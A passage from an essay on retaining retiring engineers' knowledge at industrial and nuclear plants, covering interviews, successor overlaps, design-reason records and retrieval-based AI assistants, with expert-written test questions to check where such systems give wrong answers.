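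Orr observed technicians closely but did not measure how much they learned from each story. Repairing photocopiers also gave them frequent practice and quick feedback, since they could see whether the machine worked afterwards. Hazard analysts rarely get such feedback, so stories about hazards can spread mistakes as easily as knowledge, as happened with the false belief about Grangemouth's trip.

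### Passing the knowledge on

Four methods cover most of what an engineering organisation needs, and none of them is enough alone.

| Method | What it passes on best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews about past incidents | Warning signs, old mistakes, unusual faults | The expert leaves out what seems obvious |
| Overlap with a successor | Habits, contacts, how the plant behaves in different seasons | Nothing unusual happens during the overlap |
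| Records of design reasons | Why a choice was made and what it depends on | Nobody updates the record after a change |
| Shared fault-finding | How to narrow down a fault | The expert solves it while the successor watches |

TVA's interview questions are good at drawing out specifics. Interviewers ask experts what they would tell a replacement if they had only one day left. They also ask about shortcuts in diagnosis, patterns that predict a major failure, and sounds or readings that seem alarming but are routine. For the separator, the interviewer could go through the last ten faults and ask at each step what the expert noticed, what else it could have been, and what ruled that out. Experts tend to give more detail when asked about a real event than when asked to explain how to find faults.

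During an overlap, the successor learns things that an interviewer would not know to ask about. One day a week for 46 weeks takes 368 hours, which costs £36,800 at £100 an hour if the successor produces nothing else on those days. Four 90-minute interviews take two people a total of 12 hours and cost £1,200. The overlap is worth the extra money if it lowers the chance of a £1 million loss by about 4 percentage points. If the year passes without a serious fault, the company can recreate past faults on a simulator.

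A record of design reasons can be short, as long as it states what would make the decision wrong. For the separator it might read:

- **Decision:** no additional relief valve for a failed inlet valve.
- **Reason:** the high-pressure trip closes a separate shutdown valve.
- **Depends on:** a working trip, with a successful test in the last 12 months.
- **If that changes:** the relief valve releases only 12 tonnes of gas an hour and 40 can enter, so shut down the separator until an engineer has reviewed it.

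Grangemouth needed a note like the fourth line, attached to the trip itself. The people who later thought the trip unnecessary would have been more likely to see it there than filed with the 1980 study.

In shared fault-finding, the successor should diagnose first and the expert should comment afterwards. Forming their own view first also protects engineers from adopting an AI's draft too quickly. For example, if a pressure reading rises and the successor suspects the inlet valve, the expert might point out that the outlet temperature has not moved, so the transmitter is more likely to be at fault. The successor learns to check the outlet temperature too, which the expert might never have mentioned in an interview.

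People also need a reason to share what they know. The IAEA notes that some experts fear losing their status or their job if they do, while others do not think they know anything worth recording. Experts will probably say little in knowledge-retention interviews if the company announces job cuts in the same month. A company can encourage them to share by giving them time to do it, crediting them by name and offering paid consulting days after they retire.

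### Using AI as the store

Interviews and design records soon add up to more pages than anyone will read. Many companies therefore want an AI system that answers questions from them. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation, which works in four steps:

1. Software splits the documents into short passages.
2. An encoder converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
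3. When an engineer types a question, the encoder converts that too, and the software picks out the passages with the closest match.
4. A language model receives the question with those passages and writes an answer that cites them.

The company can add a document without retraining the language model, and the engineer can open the cited passage to check the answer.

Cervera (2026), in *Expert Mind*, proposes a system for retaining experts' knowledge in the energy industry, with interviews as a main source. Experts talk through realistic decisions in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes and think aloud while they work on real or simulated problems. A language model sorts the transcripts into facts, rules for deciding, warning signs and lessons, and the expert checks each item before it is stored. Cervera has no results yet but, based on similar systems, forecasts 78 to 85% accuracy on factual claims.

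Interviews capture only what experts can put into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to overcome this limit by having GPT-4o infer know-how from what experts did. They gave it 320 mathematics tutoring conversations that included expert teachers' replies to pupils' mistakes, and asked it to write down how experts decide what to say. Groups of about 90 novices then wrote their own replies, each group with different guidance. The table shows how far each group fell short of the experts on a ten-point scale.

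| Guidance for the novices | Gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| Steps that researchers drew from interviews with experts | 0.43 points |
| Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations | 0.48 points |
| Steps that GPT-4o drew from the conversations | −0.09 points |

The last group did significantly better than all the others, but its advantage over the group with interview-based guidance came from a more caring tone. The two groups' replies did not differ significantly in usefulness, which is what matters for a relief valve. GPT-4o also scored the replies. The study gives a company good reason to keep examples of its experts' work, such as drafts with their corrections, alongside the interviews, but it does not show that a model can extract the experts' technical judgement.

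Knowledge can also be scattered among colleagues. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an AI agent questioned the employees of simulated companies to piece together a description of a data table. It recovered 94.9% of the information, often without reaching the person it came from. Real employees forget, misremember and ignore messages, so this result is weak evidence of how well the agent would work in a real plant. The approach could still help an interviewer identify whom to talk to.

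### Where retrieval goes wrong

A retrieval system is most useful when one current document contains the answer. Its design makes other questions risky, as three about the separator illustrate:

| Question | What the records contain | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the site move the valve in 2009? | A drawing of the new position, without a reason | A common reason for moving valves, such as easier access |
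| At what pressure does the trip act? | 9.5 bar in an old revision, 9 bar in the current one | 9.5 bar, if the old wording is closer to the question |
| Does the trip work? | A diagram that shows it, and no record that anyone disconnected it | Yes, citing the diagram |

Only the expert can supply a missing reason, preferably before leaving. For conflicting revisions, the company can remove old versions or label them with their dates and status, and have the system display both values when they differ. The newest document is not always right, so someone has to check at the plant which value is correct.

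The third question is the hardest because the system can work as designed and still give the wrong answer. The citation is genuine and the diagram does show a trip, but the diagram is wrong. Telling the model to answer only from its sources does not help here, though it does help with the first question, where the right response is that the records give no reason. When asked about a safeguard, the system should also give the date of the safeguard's last test, or state that it found no record of one, and the engineer should treat a missing test as a reason to go and check the equipment.

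### Assistants at nuclear plants

The largest recent rollout is in the American nuclear industry. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), developed with industry bodies. One part answers questions from regulations, standards and technical reports, and another searches accounts of past events at nuclear plants. Staff at several companies, including Constellation, tried it for six months, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Constellation runs 21 reactors and hopes that such tools will support knowledge transfer. By October, the operators of most of the 94 American reactors had accepted an offer of some kind of AI, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

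This shows that plants want such assistants, but not that the answers are right. NIVA's sources also cover the whole industry, so they would not explain why a particular site moved a valve. Atomic Canyon sells a separate product, Neutron, that connects to a plant's own procedures and maintenance history, but it can only use what the plant wrote down and software can read. Nuclear Engineering International notes that much of this material is in scanned files.

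Evidence on accuracy comes mainly from vendors. Atomic Canyon says its search model puts the correct result in the top ten about 98% of the time and in the top five about 93% of the time. Those figures measure whether the search finds a document, not whether the language model then answers correctly. If a question needs three documents and the misses are unrelated, the chance of finding all three falls to about 94% in the top ten (0.98³) and 80% in the top five (0.93³).

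Independent figures are harder to find. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) labels every screenshot as unverified output and gives no accuracy results. Austin, a member of the research institute that managed the project, presented it at the American nuclear regulator's AI symposium. Idaho National Laboratory agreed in 2025 to develop a public benchmark for nuclear retrieval systems with the vendor Atomic Canyon, which set a six-month timetable, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026, and a vendor that helps design a benchmark may have an advantage on it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, by Boring, Spielman and colleagues at the laboratory, presents a method for such evaluations that covers tests of the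 people using a system as well as of the system itself.

A public benchmark would help a plant choose a product, but it could not show whether the product gives correct answers about that plant. The plant has to test that itself, and it needs the expert to do so.

### Letting the expert set the exam

Before leaving, the expert writes questions that the system has not seen and answers them before looking at the system's answers. Some questions should have no answer in the records, to test whether the system declines when it should. The successor and an operator should also add questions, since experts may not think to ask about things they consider obvious.

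Suppose the expert marks 40 answers about the separator. The results are invented:

| Type of question | Right | No answer given | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in one current document | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Fact on which revisions conflict | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Reason recorded only in an interview | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Nothing in the records | 0 | 4 | 6 |

In the last row, "no answer" is the correct response, so the system handled 25 of the 40 questions correctly. More importantly, it is fairly dependable on documented facts but invented answers to six of the ten questions that the records did not cover. With only ten such questions, the true rate of invented answers could be from about 31% to 83%, but even 31% is too high for questions about safeguards.

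The same answers can test the successor. The successor receives all 40 without the expert's marks, has access to the records and the plant, and decides which to act on. If the successor challenges 5 of the 13 wrong answers, the other 8 would have gone unchallenged once the expert had left. That number directly measures what the plant is about to lose, and it may persuade a manager to pay for a longer overlap when a warning about "tacit knowledge" would not.

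The expert then records the missing answers and corrects the outdated documents. Repeating the same 40 questions would show only that the system can find the newly added information. The expert should therefore write 80 questions at the start and hold back 40 of them for a second round. Cervera also proposes that other experts, who cannot see the system's sources, rate its answers. This guards against an expert who is wrong about the plant, or who rates answers generously because they sound familiar.

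After the expert leaves, the organisation can rerun the questions whenever the supplier changes the model. Each question needs a date and a note of what its answer depends on, because an answer about the trip goes out of date when someone replaces the trip. A retired expert could come back for two days a year to write new questions, which would cost about £1,600 at £100 an hour.

### Whether AI fills the gap or hides it

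One reason to use AI to store experts' knowledge is that the experts are leaving anyway. Cervera cites a 2021 estimate that up to half of the experienced staff at major oil and gas companies might retire within a decade. Without AI, a plant that has lost its expert is left with old files that nobody opens. An AI system can find the right page in seconds and answer questions at any hour, and a new engineer may ask it things that would be embarrassing to ask a senior colleague.

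The opposing argument is that good answers to everyday questions can hide the loss of expertise until something unusual happens, which is unusual partly because nobody has written about it. In the meantime, managers may shorten the overlap or leave the post empty, and juniors may stop having the conversations in which Orr's technicians learned to diagnose faults. The accounting firm that withdrew its software had gone years without noticing its own loss of skill.

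An overall accuracy score can hide what a plant loses when an experienced engineer leaves. Suppose engineers ask a system 1,000 questions a year. It answers 95% of the 990 routine ones correctly, and an experienced engineer helps it get 3 of the 10 unusual ones right. The overall score is 94.4%. If that engineer leaves and all ten unusual answers are then wrong, the score drops only to 94.1%. A manager would probably not notice the change on a monthly report, even though the plant could no longer handle the events most likely to hurt someone.

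Each side is probably right about different questions. The evidence supports using AI to find what an organisation has recorded, but it does not yet support leaving a critical post empty because the AI has access to the files. A sensible rule is to keep the post's criticality score unchanged until the successor has passed the expert's second set of questions using the AI, and a drill with it switched off.

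At Longford, a retrieval system might have given an operator the minimum safe temperatures if the manuals contained them and the operator had thought to ask, but it could not have provided the results of a HAZOP that Esso never carried out.
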